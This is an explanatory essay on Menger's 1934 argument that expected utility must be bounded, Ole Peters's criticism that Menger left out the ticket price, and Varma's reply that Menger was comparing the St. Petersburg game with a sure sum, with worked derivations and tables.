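# Ole Peters's criticism of Karl Menger's argument for bounded utility

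## Menger's argument that utility must be bounded

Karl Menger, a Viennese mathematician, argued in 1934 that anyone who chooses by expected utility must have a utility function with an upper limit, because he could construct a game of chance of infinite value for any function without an upper limit. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) answered that Menger had left the price of a ticket out of the calculation, and that his argument therefore does not rule out the logarithm, the best-known utility function without an upper limit. Both arguments start from a puzzle two centuries older than Menger's paper.

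### The St. Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player receives 2^(n−1) units of money. The payout is one unit if the first heads comes on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is (1/2)^n, so each possible n contributes (1/2)^n · 2^(n−1) = 1/2 to the expected payout. Since n can be any positive integer, the expected payout is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which is infinite.

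Mathematicians before the eighteenth century took the expected payout as the fair value of a gamble. By that standard any ticket price for this game is worth paying, because the expected payout is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much. The player wins only one or two units three times in four. The expected payout is infinite because of prizes that almost nobody will collect. If the game stops after forty tosses, the expected payout is 20 units, and half a unit of that depends on a prize of about 550 billion.

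According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the St. Petersburg problem with a die in a letter of 1713, and Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin in 1728. Cramer thought that no reasonable person would pay twenty ducats to play.

### Expected utility and the logarithm

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel proposed the solution that textbooks still teach. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954), first published in Latin in 1738, begins with a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying nothing or twenty thousand ducats. The ticket's expected payout is ten thousand ducats, but the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for nine thousand, while a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that people should weigh the usefulness of money rather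 than its amount. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth is x, a tiny gain dx adds utility proportional to dx/x, and summing these increments of utility gives a logarithm. The utility of wealth w is therefore ln(w), up to a choice of scale. Every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, about 0.69, whether from a hundred ducats to two hundred or from one million to two million. The function has no upper limit, though it climbs very slowly, and it falls to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero.

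For a player with wealth W who receives the St. Petersburg game as a gift, the expected gain in logarithmic utility is the sum over all n of

(1/2)^n · ln((W + 2^(n−1)) / W).

Far along the series, each further toss doubles the prize, which adds only about 0.69 to the logarithm, but also halves the probability. The terms therefore shrink quickly, and their sum is finite. Bernoulli converted this sum back into money and found that the game is worth exactly two ducats to someone with nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, about four to someone with a hundred, and about six to someone with a thousand. These values are for a player who already owns the game. Bernoulli added that the price a buyer should pay differs somewhat from them, though very little if the buyer is rich.

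Cramer had reached similar results ten years earlier in two ways. He first supposed that all sums above 2^24 ducats, nearly 17 million, are equally useful, which made the game worth 13 ducats. He then conceded that a hundred million pleases people more than ten million, so he assumed instead that utility is proportional to the square root of money, which gave a value of about 2.9 ducats.

### Menger's game

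A utility function is bounded if no outcome can raise utility above some fixed number, and unbounded otherwise. Cramer's capped function is bounded, while the square root and the logarithm are unbounded. Menger argued against Bernoulli that the logarithm gives the St. Petersburg game a finite expected utility only because its prizes grow too slowly to make the expected utility infinite.

His construction is easiest to follow backwards. Take a player with wealth W and logarithmic utility, and ask how large the prize for a first heads on toss n must be if the gain in utility is to equal 2^n. Final wealth must satisfy ln(final wealth / W) = 2^n, so final wealth is W·exp(2^n) and the prize is W·exp(2^n) − W. A game with these payouts is Menger's game. Its nth outcome has probability (1/2)^n and therefore adds

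(1/2)^n · 2^n = 1

to the expected gain in log utility. Every outcome adds 1, so the sum diverges, just as the expected payout did in the original game. The table compares the two games, taking a wealth of 100 units for the original.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Original payout | Added to expected log gain (W = 100) | Menger's payout | Added to expected log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
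| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.0050 | 6.4 W | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.0050 | 54 W | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.0049 | 2,980 W | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 0.0046 | 7.9 × 10^13 W | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 0.0018 | 5.2 × 10^444 W | 1 |

Peters compared the 1967 English translation, by Schoellkopf and Mellon, with the German and found that page 217 repeatedly misprints Menger's e^(2^n) as e^(2n). With the misprinted payouts of W·exp(2n) − W, the nth outcome would add only 2n/2^n. These terms sum to 4, so there would be no paradox.

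### From the logarithm to every unbounded function

The argument works for any unbounded utility function U, not only the logarithm. For each n there is some prize x_n with U(x_n) at least 2^n. If the game pays x_n when the first heads comes on toss n, each outcome contributes at least (1/2)^n · 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. For Cramer's square root, prizes of x_n = 4^n are enough. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer 2010) locates this general claim at pages 468 and following of the German paper. Philosophers today often leave out money and define the game by prizes worth 2^n units on the player's own utility scale.

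Conversely, suppose that U never exceeds some number M. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of p_n · U(x_n), where the probabilities p_n add up to 1. Replacing each U(x_n) with M cannot lower the sum, and the result is M. So no gamble has an expected utility above M, however its prizes grow. An upper bound on U is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent any gamble from having an expected utility of plus infinity. It does not rule out an expected utility of minus infinity, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow later required a lower bound as well.

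A finite value can still be enormous. Suppose a player's gain in utility is logarithmic up to a ceiling of 1,024 (2^10) and constant above it. In Menger's game, the first ten outcomes each add 1 to the expected gain in utility, and all the later ones together add 1 more, for a total of 11. A certain gain would have to be about 60,000 times the player's present wealth to give the same utility.

### The premise about normal people

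One could accept the mathematics so far and still keep an unbounded utility function, conceding that some games have infinite expected utility. Menger needed a further premise about behaviour to rule that out. In the 1967 translation he declares it obvious that, even in the modified game, "no normal person would risk his total fortune or a substantial amount". He had said much the same about any sane person playing the original game.

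Menger offered the premise as self-evident. Bernoulli had earlier expressed a similar view, writing that a man who risks his entire fortune acts like a simpleton, however great the possible gain. More recently, *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* reports the same intuition, that people would pay no more than a modest sum for any of Menger's enlarged games. But Menger's wording mixes a claim about what people do ("normal") with a claim about what they ought to do ("sane"), and these need different support. If the premise is about rationality, some philosophers would reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, who argue that it is worth paying any finite amount to play the St. Petersburg game, because the game is better than every shortened version of it and the values of those versions rise without limit.

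The mathematics also does not match the premise, because the expected-utility sum describes a game that the player receives free, whereas the premise concerns what a player would put at risk. Arrow, restating Menger in 1951, inferred from the infinite expected utility that the player would pay any finite amount, which is contrary to intuition. Peters disputes this inference, arguing that the ticket price never enters the sum. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger was comparing the game with a guaranteed amount of money and needed no ticket price.

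### Menger's other explanations

Menger thought that a ceiling on utility explains only part of people's caution. According to *Ethics and economics in Karl Menger*, a historical study, he pointed out that people also depart from mathematical expectation in much simpler games, such as those offering a single very large prize at a very small probability or a moderate prize at a very high one. He explained this by arguing that most people underrate very small and very high probabilities and overrate middling ones. He also held that a person's attitude to risk depends on wealth, the amount needed to maintain the present standard of living, and the smaller amount needed to stay alive. He thought a rational person looks above all at how much wealth is left once the present standard is safe.

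Underrating small probabilities does not by itself keep the value of an enlarged game finite. If a player treats the probability (1/2)^n as some smaller positive weight q_n, prizes with utility 1/q_n again make every outcome add 1 to the game's value. On Neugebauer's reading, Menger assumed that people treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, which makes the sum finite whatever the utility function. Without a cut-off, only a bounded utility function keeps the value of every such game finite. Expected utility theory allows no cut-off, since it weights each outcome by its actual probability, however small. Seidl (2012) makes the related point that suitable changes to either the winnings or the probabilities can remove or restore a Petersburg paradox, and thinks that economists have overlooked the probabilities.

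### Publication and reception

Menger was the son of Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school of economics. After his father died in 1921, he prepared the second edition of his father's *Grundsätze*. He wrote his paper on the St. Petersburg game in 1923, the year that edition came out. Hans Mayer, who edited the *Zeitschrift für Nationalökonomie*, rejected the paper because it had too many formulas. In *The role of uncertainty in economics*, Menger (1979) recalled that the paper was essentially complete by 1923 and that he presented it to the Viennese Economic Society in 1927. It was published in 1934, after Oskar Morgenstern, who did not object to the mathematics, became the journal's editor.

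Menger's paper was influential partly through Morgenstern. Neugebauer credits Menger's discussion with prompting Morgenstern and John von Neumann to add their axioms for expected utility to the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1947. Economists almost all agreed that utility must be bounded. Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, wrote in 1976 that utility would have to be bounded to avoid paradoxes like Bernoulli's and Menger's. Paul Samuelson complained in 1977 about all the talk of sane and normal people, but called the paper a modern classic that "stands above all criticism". Arrow still credited Menger with a deeper understanding of the problem in 2009.

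T. M. Ryan objected in 1974 that requiring bounded utility seemed to rule out many of the functions that are easiest to work with, including the logarithm. Arrow admitted in reply that the requirement met "a good deal of resistance". This resistance was to the consequences of the argument, and Peters, writing in 2011, knew of nobody who had explicitly disputed the argument itself.

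## Peters's claim that Menger left out the ticket price

Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, proposed that a player should consider how fast wealth grows over many rounds rather than the expected payout of one round. The formula for this growth rate is the same as the formula for the expected change in logarithmic utility. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, so Menger's argument that utility must be bounded, if correct, would seem to rule out Peters's solution too. This led Peters to examine Menger's reasoning.

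### Growth over time

An expected payout is an average over all possible outcomes, as if many copies of the player each played once and shared the winnings. A real player gambles in sequence, and each win or loss changes the wealth available for the next gamble. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, give the example of a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average wealth of many players rises by 5% a round. But over a long run a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round.

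The same reasoning applies to the St. Petersburg game. Let W be the player's wealth, P the ticket price and D(n) the payout if the first heads comes on toss n. One round then multiplies wealth by (W − P + D(n))/W. Over many rounds, each n comes up in a proportion (1/2)^n of them. Multiplying the factors together and taking the logarithm gives a growth rate per round of

Σ (1/2)^n · ln((W − P + D(n)) / W).

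This is the time-average growth rate. It also equals the expected net change in logarithmic utility from buying a ticket, but here the logarithm comes from compounding, not from an assumption about how much people enjoy money. Peters advises against saying that the growth rate justifies logarithmic utility, because that would confuse time with usefulness.

The derivation assumes that the player keeps meeting equivalent gambles, although wealth changes after every round. Peters replies that equivalent gambles do recur over a long enough life, and that they can be grouped because the order of multiplication does not matter. He also assumes that wealth compounds. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that if each round added or subtracted amounts that did not depend on wealth, the relevant function would be a straight line rather than a logarithm. Both functions are unbounded, so Menger's requirement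 would exclude both.

### Four rules for buying a ticket

Peters set out the dispute by comparing four rules across three games. Game A is the original St. Petersburg game, with payout 2^(n−1). Game B is Menger's game, with payout W·exp(2^n) − W, where W is the player's wealth. Game C is a milder version that Peters devised, with payout exp(2^n), which does not depend on W. Under each rule, the player should buy a ticket if the quantity in the second column of the table is positive. Angle brackets stand for expected values. The prices are for a player with wealth of 100.

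| Rule | Quantity | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money (criterion i) | ⟨D⟩ − P | Any price | Any price | Any price |
| Net utility (criterion ii) | ⟨ln(W + D − P)⟩ − ln W | Below 4.36 | Below 739 | Below 107.4 |
| Bernoulli's stake rule (criterion iii) | ⟨ln(W + D)⟩ − ln W − [ln W − ln(W − P)] | Below 4.21 | Below 100 | Below 100 |
| Free ticket (criterion iv) | ⟨ln(W + D)⟩ − ln W | Any price | Any price | Any price |

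Peters traced the expected-money rule to Christiaan Huygens, who wrote the first treatise on expectation in 1657, and the free-ticket rule to Menger. The free-ticket rule contains no ticket price, so anyone following it would buy a ticket at any price for any raffle with a prize. This is not a fair summary of Menger, who inferred from an infinite expected gain, not merely a positive one, that a player would pay a great deal. However, Peters's objection to the missing ticket price does not depend on attributing the rule to Menger.

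### Bernoulli's stake rule

The net-utility rule subtracts the ticket price from final wealth in every outcome, whereas Bernoulli's stake rule treats the payouts and the price separately. Bernoulli calculated the average gain in utility from the prizes, then found the loss of wealth that would reduce utility by the same amount. He reasoned that in a fair game the disutility of losing must equal the utility of winning, so nobody should stake more than that loss of wealth.

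If G is the expected gain in logarithmic utility from a free ticket, the highest acceptable price satisfies ln(W/(W − P)) = G, which gives

P = W · (1 − e^(−G)).

In the original game the choice of rule makes little difference, as the table shows, but the stake rule gives strange results for guaranteed prizes. Peters points out in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that under this rule nobody should pay a dollar for a guaranteed dollar. A player with 100 dollars should pay at most 99 cents for a guaranteed dollar, and at most 50 dollars for a guaranteed 100. This is because the rule measures the cost of the ticket as if the player had paid and won nothing, but measures the prize as if the player had never paid. Since each extra dollar adds less utility as wealth rises, a loss always outweighs an equal gain.

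Bernoulli's illustration makes the rule look more sensible. A player with wealth W has an equal chance of winning a sum a or losing a stake x, and Bernoulli finds that x should be at most aW/(W + a). If the player has 100 ducats and could win 100 more, the stake should be at most 50. The player loses the stake only on the losing outcome, so the expected net change in utility at that limit is zero and the two rules agree. They differ when the player pays for a ticket whatever happens, as in the St. Petersburg game.

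### Laplace and the supposed correction

According to Peters, Bernoulli failed to calculate the expected net change in utility, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the formula in 1814 without saying so, and Menger went back to Bernoulli's version and left out half of it. A press release from AIP Publishing quotes Peters as saying that Laplace corrected the error but that it was "reintroduced by Menger in 1934".

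Laplace uses the net-utility rule in *On Moral Expectation*, a chapter of his treatise on probability. He subtracts the ticket price from the player's fortune in every outcome. For a game with prizes of two francs, four francs, eight francs and so on, he finds that a player with 107.89 francs should risk no more than 7.89. He credits the principle to Bernoulli and does not mention correcting it.

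But Bernoulli had already written down the same rule. After valuing the St. Petersburg game for someone who owns it, Bernoulli turns to the price a buyer should pay and gives an equation that, in modern notation, reads

(W + 1 − P)^(1/2) · (W + 2 − P)^(1/4) · (W + 4 − P)^(1/8) · … = W.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the net-utility rule at its break-even point. Peters stated in 2010 that Bernoulli never wrote this formula down. He later conceded in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that Bernoulli had used it, but described it as an approximation to the stake rule for rich players. In Bernoulli's text, however, the equation is the exact condition for the buyer's price. For a rich buyer, Bernoulli approximates its solution by the value of the game to someone who already owns it. For a player with 100 ducats, the exact price is about 4.36 ducats and the approximation is about 4.39.

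Bernoulli gave two rules that disagree, and he used the better one for the game in question. Laplace used the same rule for that game, so he had no error to correct. This weakens Peters's historical account, but it doesn't settle whether Menger's inference was sound.

### The worst outcome in Menger's game

Peters's first technical objection is to Menger's premise that no normal person would risk a total fortune, or a substantial part of it, on the enlarged game. The smallest prize in that game, paid when the coin lands heads on the first toss, is W(e² − 1), or about 6.4 times the player's present wealth W. Someone who pays an entire fortune for a ticket therefore ends with at least about 6.4 times that fortune. Even if the ticket costs twice the player's wealth, which would require borrowing, the worst result is a net gain of about 440%. The player can lose money only if the ticket costs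 more than about 6.4 times present wealth, and can lose everything only if it costs at least about 7.4 times present wealth.

Menger might have meant "risk" literally, in which case the premise applies only to people who borrow several times what they own. Peters thinks this unlikely. Menger had written of the original game that a sane player will not pay even a high price that he could afford, which suggests that by "risk" he meant "pay for a ticket". The ticket price and the amount at risk are almost the same in the original game, since the smallest prize is one unit, but they are very different in the enlarged game. Peters concludes that Menger had not noticed how much he had changed the game.

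The objection is correct about Menger's game as written, since a normal person might well pay everything they have for a guaranteed sixfold return. But Peters himself fixed this fault with game C, in which the smallest prize is e², about 7.4 units, however rich the player is. Someone who spends all of their 10,000 units on a ticket has a one-half chance of ending with 7.4 units and a seven-eighths chance of ending with less than 3,000. The expected gain in log utility from a free ticket is still infinite, so Menger could have made his argument with this game and kept his premise about normal people.

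### The utility lost by paying

Peters regarded his second objection as the main one. Menger showed that a free ticket brings an infinite expected gain in log utility and seems to have assumed that any finite price must be negligible beside it. With a utility function proportional to money that would be right, since a finite price costs a finite amount of utility. With the logarithm it need not be. The utility lost by paying P is

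ln(W / (W − P)),

which is 0.69 for half the player's wealth, 4.6 for 99% of it and 13.8 for all but a millionth. As P approaches W, the loss grows without limit. A finite price can therefore cost an infinite amount of utility, and Menger's calculation leaves this out. Arrow's restatement, that the player would pay any finite amount, is false for a player who follows Bernoulli's stake rule.

At a price of exactly W, the rule sets an infinite gain against an infinite loss, and the difference between them has no definite value. To find out what this means, Peters considered a capped version of Menger's game. If no heads appears in the first n_max tosses, the game ends and the player gets the ticket price back. Each permitted toss adds 1 to the expected gain, so the total gain is n_max, and the stake rule breaks even when

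ln(W / (W − P)) = n_max, or P = W · (1 − exp(−n_max)).

The break-even price is 63% of the player's wealth with a cap of one toss and 99.3% with a cap of five. It stays below 100% for any finite cap. The last column of the table below shows the results of applying the net-utility rule to the same capped games.

| Maximum number of tosses | Break-even price, stake rule | Break-even price, net-utility rule |
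|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 W | 6.389 W |
| 2 | 0.865 W | 7.244 W |
| 3 | 0.950 W | 7.369 W |
| 5 | 0.993 W | 7.389 W |

The one-toss game also shows how cautious the stake rule is. Under the rule, the player should refuse a ticket priced at 64% of wealth, even though the player would either win 6.4 times present wealth or get a refund, and so could not lose money.

Peters argued from the capped games that the infinite loss outweighs the infinite gain. The break-even price stays below W however many tosses the game allows, and in his view only events of zero probability could make the rule favour buying at every price up to W. He concluded that the player should not buy at a price of W or more, where the formula is undefined. On this reading, the paradox disappears because there is a finite price at which the player refuses to buy.

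### Prices below the player's wealth

The capped games support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Suppose that the price is 99% of the player's wealth. Paying it lowers utility by 4.6, so five tosses are enough to make the expected gain in utility larger than the loss. Each further toss adds 1 to the expected gain, which is therefore infinite without a cap. If the price is 99.99% of wealth, ten tosses are enough. At any fixed price below W, the loss is finite and the expected gain in the uncapped game is infinite, so the player should buy. This conclusion does not depend on events of zero probability, because a finite number of tosses is enough to make the gain exceed the loss.

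The two infinities occur together only when the price equals W, and there the result depends on the order in which one takes the limits. If the price rises to W while the cap stays fixed, the total falls to minus infinity. If one removes the cap first, the total is plus infinity at every price below W and remains so as the price rises toward W. So it would be wrong to say that Menger's total tends to minus infinity.

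Peters had admitted this in 2010, writing that the expression is positively infinite at prices below the player's wealth and undefined otherwise, and that "it is never zero (or negative)". He responded by examining how the infinities build up in the capped games. But the break-even prices in those games rise towards W as the cap rises, and the uncapped formula gives the same upper limit directly.

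The objection establishes a ceiling on the price. Under the stake rule, no price of W or more has a positive value, so Menger's infinite sum does not imply that a player with logarithmic utility would pay any finite price, however large. But the objection does not make the sum finite or give a reason to refuse a price just below W, so even on Peters's own terms the player would still pay almost all their wealth.

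### The version with Gell-Mann

The later paper with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, which appeared in the journal *Chaos* in 2016, puts the objection more carefully. Peters and Gell-Mann drop the stake rule, which they regard as inconsistent with expected utility theory, and use the net-utility rule instead. They separate out the outcome with the smallest payout, D(1), which contributes

(1/2) · ln((W + D(1) − P) / W)

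to the expected net change in utility. As the price approaches W + D(1), this term falls to minus infinity, because the player now has a one-half chance of losing everything. In Menger's game the ceiling is W·e², about 7.4 times the player's wealth.

Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that the expected net change is infinite at every lower price, and that taking both limits together leaves an indeterminate "−∞ + ∞". They no longer claim that one infinity dominates the other. They argue that the negative infinity has a physical meaning, since a player whose wealth compounds can never recover from zero, while the positive infinity requires a game with no limit on the number of tosses. However fast the larger prizes grow, a player with logarithmic utility will not pay more than W + D(1), whereas a player whose utility is proportional to money has no such limit.

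The two utility functions do differ in this way, and Menger overlooked it. But the new ceiling allows even more extreme purchases than the old one. At a price of 7.38 times present wealth, the player has a one-half chance of ending with less than 1% of that wealth, yet should still buy under the net-utility rule. Peters doubted that anyone should follow the rule so literally in a game offered only once. Because the sum is infinite, a player who could repeat the game forever, on the same terms relative to wealth, would eventually outpace any fixed exponential rate of growth, however bad the early rounds were.

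Peters has not given a consistent account of how Menger went wrong. In their paper, Peters and Gell-Mann suppose that Menger must have been unaware of Laplace's version. In a later blog post, *Doing a Laplace*, Peters instead supposes that Menger read Bernoulli closely in the original and became confused because Bernoulli's version did not agree with Laplace's. In the same post, he blames Menger's conclusion for the dismissal of John Kelly's 1956 work, which used long-run growth rates to decide how much to bet.

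Peters also submitted a correction to the journal that had published Menger's paper. He says the journal rejected it because, "while correct, it was not considered relevant to economics".

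## The reply that Menger was comparing the game with a sure sum

Peters's objection concerns what a player would pay for a ticket. Varma, of the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, replied in 2013 that Menger had instead asked what certain sum would be as good as being given the game. The player pays nothing in that comparison, so Menger had no ticket price to leave out. Varma was responding to Peters's earlier paper on the St. Petersburg paradox, which contains a short version of the objection, and he does not cite *Menger 1934 revisited*.

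### Samuelson's two equations

Varma concedes to Peters that an infinite expected gain in utility does not prove that anyone would pay an infinite price, because that price would also bring an infinite loss, and subtracting infinities is unreliable. But he says Menger never claimed that anyone would pay it. That is literally true, since Menger remarks, in a passage that Peters quotes, that paying an infinitely high price is impossible. However, the concession understates Peters's objection, which is that a player with logarithmic utility will refuse many finite prices too.

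Varma's main argument comes from a footnote in Samuelson's 1977 survey of the paradox. Let W be the player's wealth, U the utility function and X_i the prize if the first heads comes on toss i. The maximum buying price f satisfies

U(W) = Σ 2^(−i) · U(W − f + X_i),

and the sure equivalent f* satisfies

U(W + f*) = Σ 2^(−i) · U(W + X_i).

A buyer pays f whatever happens, so the first equation subtracts f in every outcome. In the second equation, the player chooses between the game and a gift of f*. The amount f* is also the lowest price at which a ticket holder would sell the ticket. Samuelson wrote that Bernoulli and Menger "for the most part" asked about f* rather than f.

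In the original game the distinction hardly matters. For a player with 100 ducats and logarithmic utility, f is about 4.36 ducats and f* about 4.39. Utility is concave when each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. According to Varma, Samuelson also noted that Menger recognised, on page 222 of the 1967 translation, that f is smaller than f* when utility is concave. This is true of the logarithm and the square root, because under both a richer player values the same gamble more highly, but it is not true of every concave function. If U(w) = −exp(−w), for example, wealth cancels out of both equations and f equals f*.

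In Menger's game, f and f* are very different. With logarithmic utility the second equation becomes

ln(W + f*) = ln W + 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

and no finite f* satisfies it. The maximum buying price, meanwhile, is about 7.4 times the player's wealth under the net-utility rule. The infinite loss that Peters found cannot offset the infinite gain here, because a player who receives the game free never ends with less than W. Every term in the sum is positive, and there is nothing to subtract. Varma is therefore right that a player with logarithmic utility would prefer Menger's game to any certain prize, however large.

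### A certain billion dollars

Game C, Peters's milder version with payout exp(2^n), gives a clearer example because its prizes do not depend on the player's wealth. Suppose a player with $10,000 can choose between a certain $1 billion and one free play of game C. The game pays $7.39 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $54.60 on the second, $2,981 on the third and about $8.9 million on the fourth, so the player has a 15/16 chance of receiving less than $9 million. The fifth prize is about $79 trillion, and the later ones are far larger.

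The certain billion would give the player a log utility of ln(1,000,010,000), or about 20.7. The first four outcomes of the game contribute about 9.1 to its expected log utility, and each later outcome contributes 1 more. The total passes 20.7 at the sixteenth toss. So the player should turn down the billion even if the game stops after sixteen tosses and pays nothing if none of them is heads. The preference does not depend on an infinite sum, but it does depend on enormous prizes, the sixteenth of which has more than 28,000 digits.

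The table gives f* and f for the same player in capped versions of game C, which pay nothing if heads does not appear within the permitted number of tosses. The buying prices follow the net-utility rule.

| Maximum number of tosses | Sure equivalent f* | Maximum buying price f |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about $5,800 | about $4,000 |
| 5 | about $22,000 | about $7,500 |
| 8 | about $490,000 | about $9,950 |
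| 10 | about $3.6 million | within a cent of $10,000 |
| 16 | about $1.4 billion | within a cent of $10,000 |
| 20 | about $79 billion | within a cent of $10,000 |

Once the cap is high enough, raising it by one more toss multiplies f* by about 2.7, while f stays below the player's wealth. Without a cap, f* is infinite, but f is only $10,007.39, the player's wealth plus the smallest prize.

f and f* answer different questions but are closely connected. Suppose the player has already received the billion and someone offers a ticket for game C for $1 billion. Buying leaves the player with $10,000 and the game, and refusing leaves the player with $1,000,010,000. These are the same two prospects as before. Expected utility theory ranks prospects by final wealth alone, so the player should buy the ticket, even though it costs 99.999% of their wealth. Peters's ceiling on the price rises with the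 player's wealth, so it is consistent with an infinite sure equivalent. Varma's version of the argument can also keep Menger's premise that no normal person would risk a substantial part of a fortune on such a game.

### Which question Bernoulli asked

Bernoulli asked both questions separately. His fundamental rule, in §4, is to find the mean utility of the possible gains and then the certain profit that has the same utility. This profit is f*, which he calls the value of the risk. In §7 he restates this value and then gives the stake rule for when "we wish, further, to know how large a stake" a person should venture. In §14 he applies the stake rule to a bet with two equally likely outcomes. His remark that a man who risks his entire fortune is a simpleton comes from §14, not from his discussion of the St. Petersburg game.

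When Bernoulli reaches the St. Petersburg game in §18, he returns to the rule of §4. The values of two, three, four and six ducats that he gives for players of different wealth are all sure equivalents, and he turns to the buyer's price only in §19. This counts against Peters's claim that Menger copied half of Bernoulli's criterion and forgot the rest. The expected gain in utility from a free ticket is half of the stake rule, but Bernoulli needed only that gain, converted back into money, to value the game.

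The puzzle had come to Bernoulli in both forms. He reports his cousin Nicolaus's remark that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats, which concerns f*. Bernoulli adds that nobody would buy the chance at a moderately high price, which concerns f. Cramer mixed the two. He described the amount he wanted as one whose loss would cause as much pain as the game promised pleasure, but he calculated the sum with the same utility as the game. Because he applied the square root to the prizes alone, ignoring the player's wealth, both descriptions gave him 2.9 ducats.

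### Which question Menger asked

Menger's notes to the 1954 English translation of Bernoulli's paper support Varma's reading. Note 9 works out the ordinary expected payout and finds it infinite. In note 10, Menger objects that Bernoulli cannot speak of half or a quarter of an infinite number of cases, and replaces the count of cases with a series of probabilities. He then asks what addition D to the player's fortune α "has the same value for him" as the game, and finds

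D = (α + 1)^(1/2) · (α + 2)^(1/4) · (α + 4)^(1/8) · … − α.

This D is Samuelson's f* for logarithmic utility. Neither note includes a ticket price, and Menger wrote no note on the equation for the buyer's price that follows in §19. He had read the whole translation and advised the translator, so by 1954 he must have seen Bernoulli separate the two amounts. But the notes appeared twenty years after his own paper, so they are weaker evidence of what he meant in 1934.

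The wording of the 1934 paper gives evidence both for and against this reply. Menger calculates the expected gain from a free ticket, which is the right calculation for f*. But he appeals to the behaviour of a buyer. He writes of a normal person who would not "risk" a fortune, of a player unwilling to pay a very high price that he could afford, and of the limited part of his wealth that a normal man will risk "to buy chances in games". If Samuelson was right about page 222, Menger knew that the buying price and the sure equivalent differ. He may have treated them as interchangeable because they are nearly equal in the original game, without noticing how much they differ in his own.

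Varma is not entirely consistent about whether he is defending Menger's text or repairing it. He denies that Menger made a mathematical mistake and calls the proof impeccable, but writes in his abstract that it "can be reinstated" by comparing the game with a sure payoff. Repair fits the evidence better, because Menger's calculation is correct as an account of f*, but he did not draw Varma's conclusion about sure sums from it.

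### Samuelson's and Arrow's restatements

Peters relies on two later economists to establish what Menger meant. He quotes Samuelson's statement that Menger could always construct a game "to make the compensation Paul needs again be infinite", and calls the statement incorrect. Paul is the player, and the compensation he needs is what someone would have to give him in place of the game. Samuelson's footnote makes clear that this is f*, which is infinite. Peters's criticism would apply only if Samuelson had been writing about a ticket price.

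Arrow's version is different because it is plainly about buying the game. In 1951 he concluded from the infinite expected utility that the player would be "willing to pay any finite amount of money". Peters is right that this is false for logarithmic utility. It would be true for a player whose utility is proportional to money and who can go into debt without limit, but Arrow mistakenly extended it to every unbounded utility function. He later discussed the subject with Peters and Gell-Mann, who thank him for his comments on their manuscript.

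Arrow's sentence needs only a small change to be correct. A player with logarithmic utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play Menger's game, but not every finite amount of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the modern paradox this way, measuring both the prizes and what the player gives up in units of utility.

### Varma's attack on the time argument

Varma also disputes Peters's use of time averages. He argues that the paradox cannot depend on time, because one can rebuild the game without a sequence of tosses. The player draws a random number between 0 and 1, writes it in binary, and receives 2^(n−1) if the first 1 after the point is in place n. The number 0.00101… pays 4. The chance that the first 1 falls in place n is (1/2)^n, so the prizes and probabilities are those of the St. Petersburg game. A single radioactive nucleus could supply the number.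 If a nucleus with decay constant λ decays at time t, then 1 − exp(−λt) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

His other construction keeps the coin but reads the tosses backwards. The player first tosses an auxiliary coin until heads outnumber tails, which takes N tosses. The player then tosses the main coin N times and counts back from the end to the last heads. If N is 5 and only the first toss has landed heads, the count is 5 and the prize is 16. If the fifth toss is heads as well, the count is 1 and the prize falls to 1. For a given N, the expected prize is N/2. N is certain to be finite, but its expected value is infinite, so the expected prize of the whole game is infinite too. Varma concludes that this game has no growth over time, only wild oscillation until the last toss.

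Neither construction affects Peters's argument, because his time average runs over repeated games, not over the tosses within one game. The oscillations that Varma describes are over before the player's wealth changes. In the paper that Varma was answering, Peters assumes that each lottery takes place instantaneously, with n drawn in a single step. Peters and Gell-Mann likewise assume that a round lasts equally long whatever the value of n. The growth rate depends only on the prizes, their probabilities, the ticket price and the player's wealth, so it is the same for the random number as for the coin. The reversed game has different probabilities, including a chance of about 27% that it pays nothing, but the same formula applies.

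A game offered only once is harder for Peters. He and Gell-Mann call such problems ill-conceived because every gamble affects what a person can do afterwards (someone who loses a house cannot bet it again). They admit that their methods offer little insight into a truly isolated bet, such as one made by a player who will die as soon as the coin lands.

Varma's point about sure sums also applies to Peters's rule. A gift of f* in each round produces a growth rate of ln((W + f*)/W), which is finite for any finite gift, while the growth rate from receiving Menger's game free is infinite. A player who chooses the faster growth should therefore prefer the game to any certain sum. Unlike a theory of utility, repeated play gives a reason for that choice, but only if the player is offered such games repeatedly.

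### Later treatments

The later paper by Peters and Gell-Mann does not discuss the comparison with a sure sum. It restates the case against Menger entirely in terms of ticket prices, and its reference list does not include Varma.

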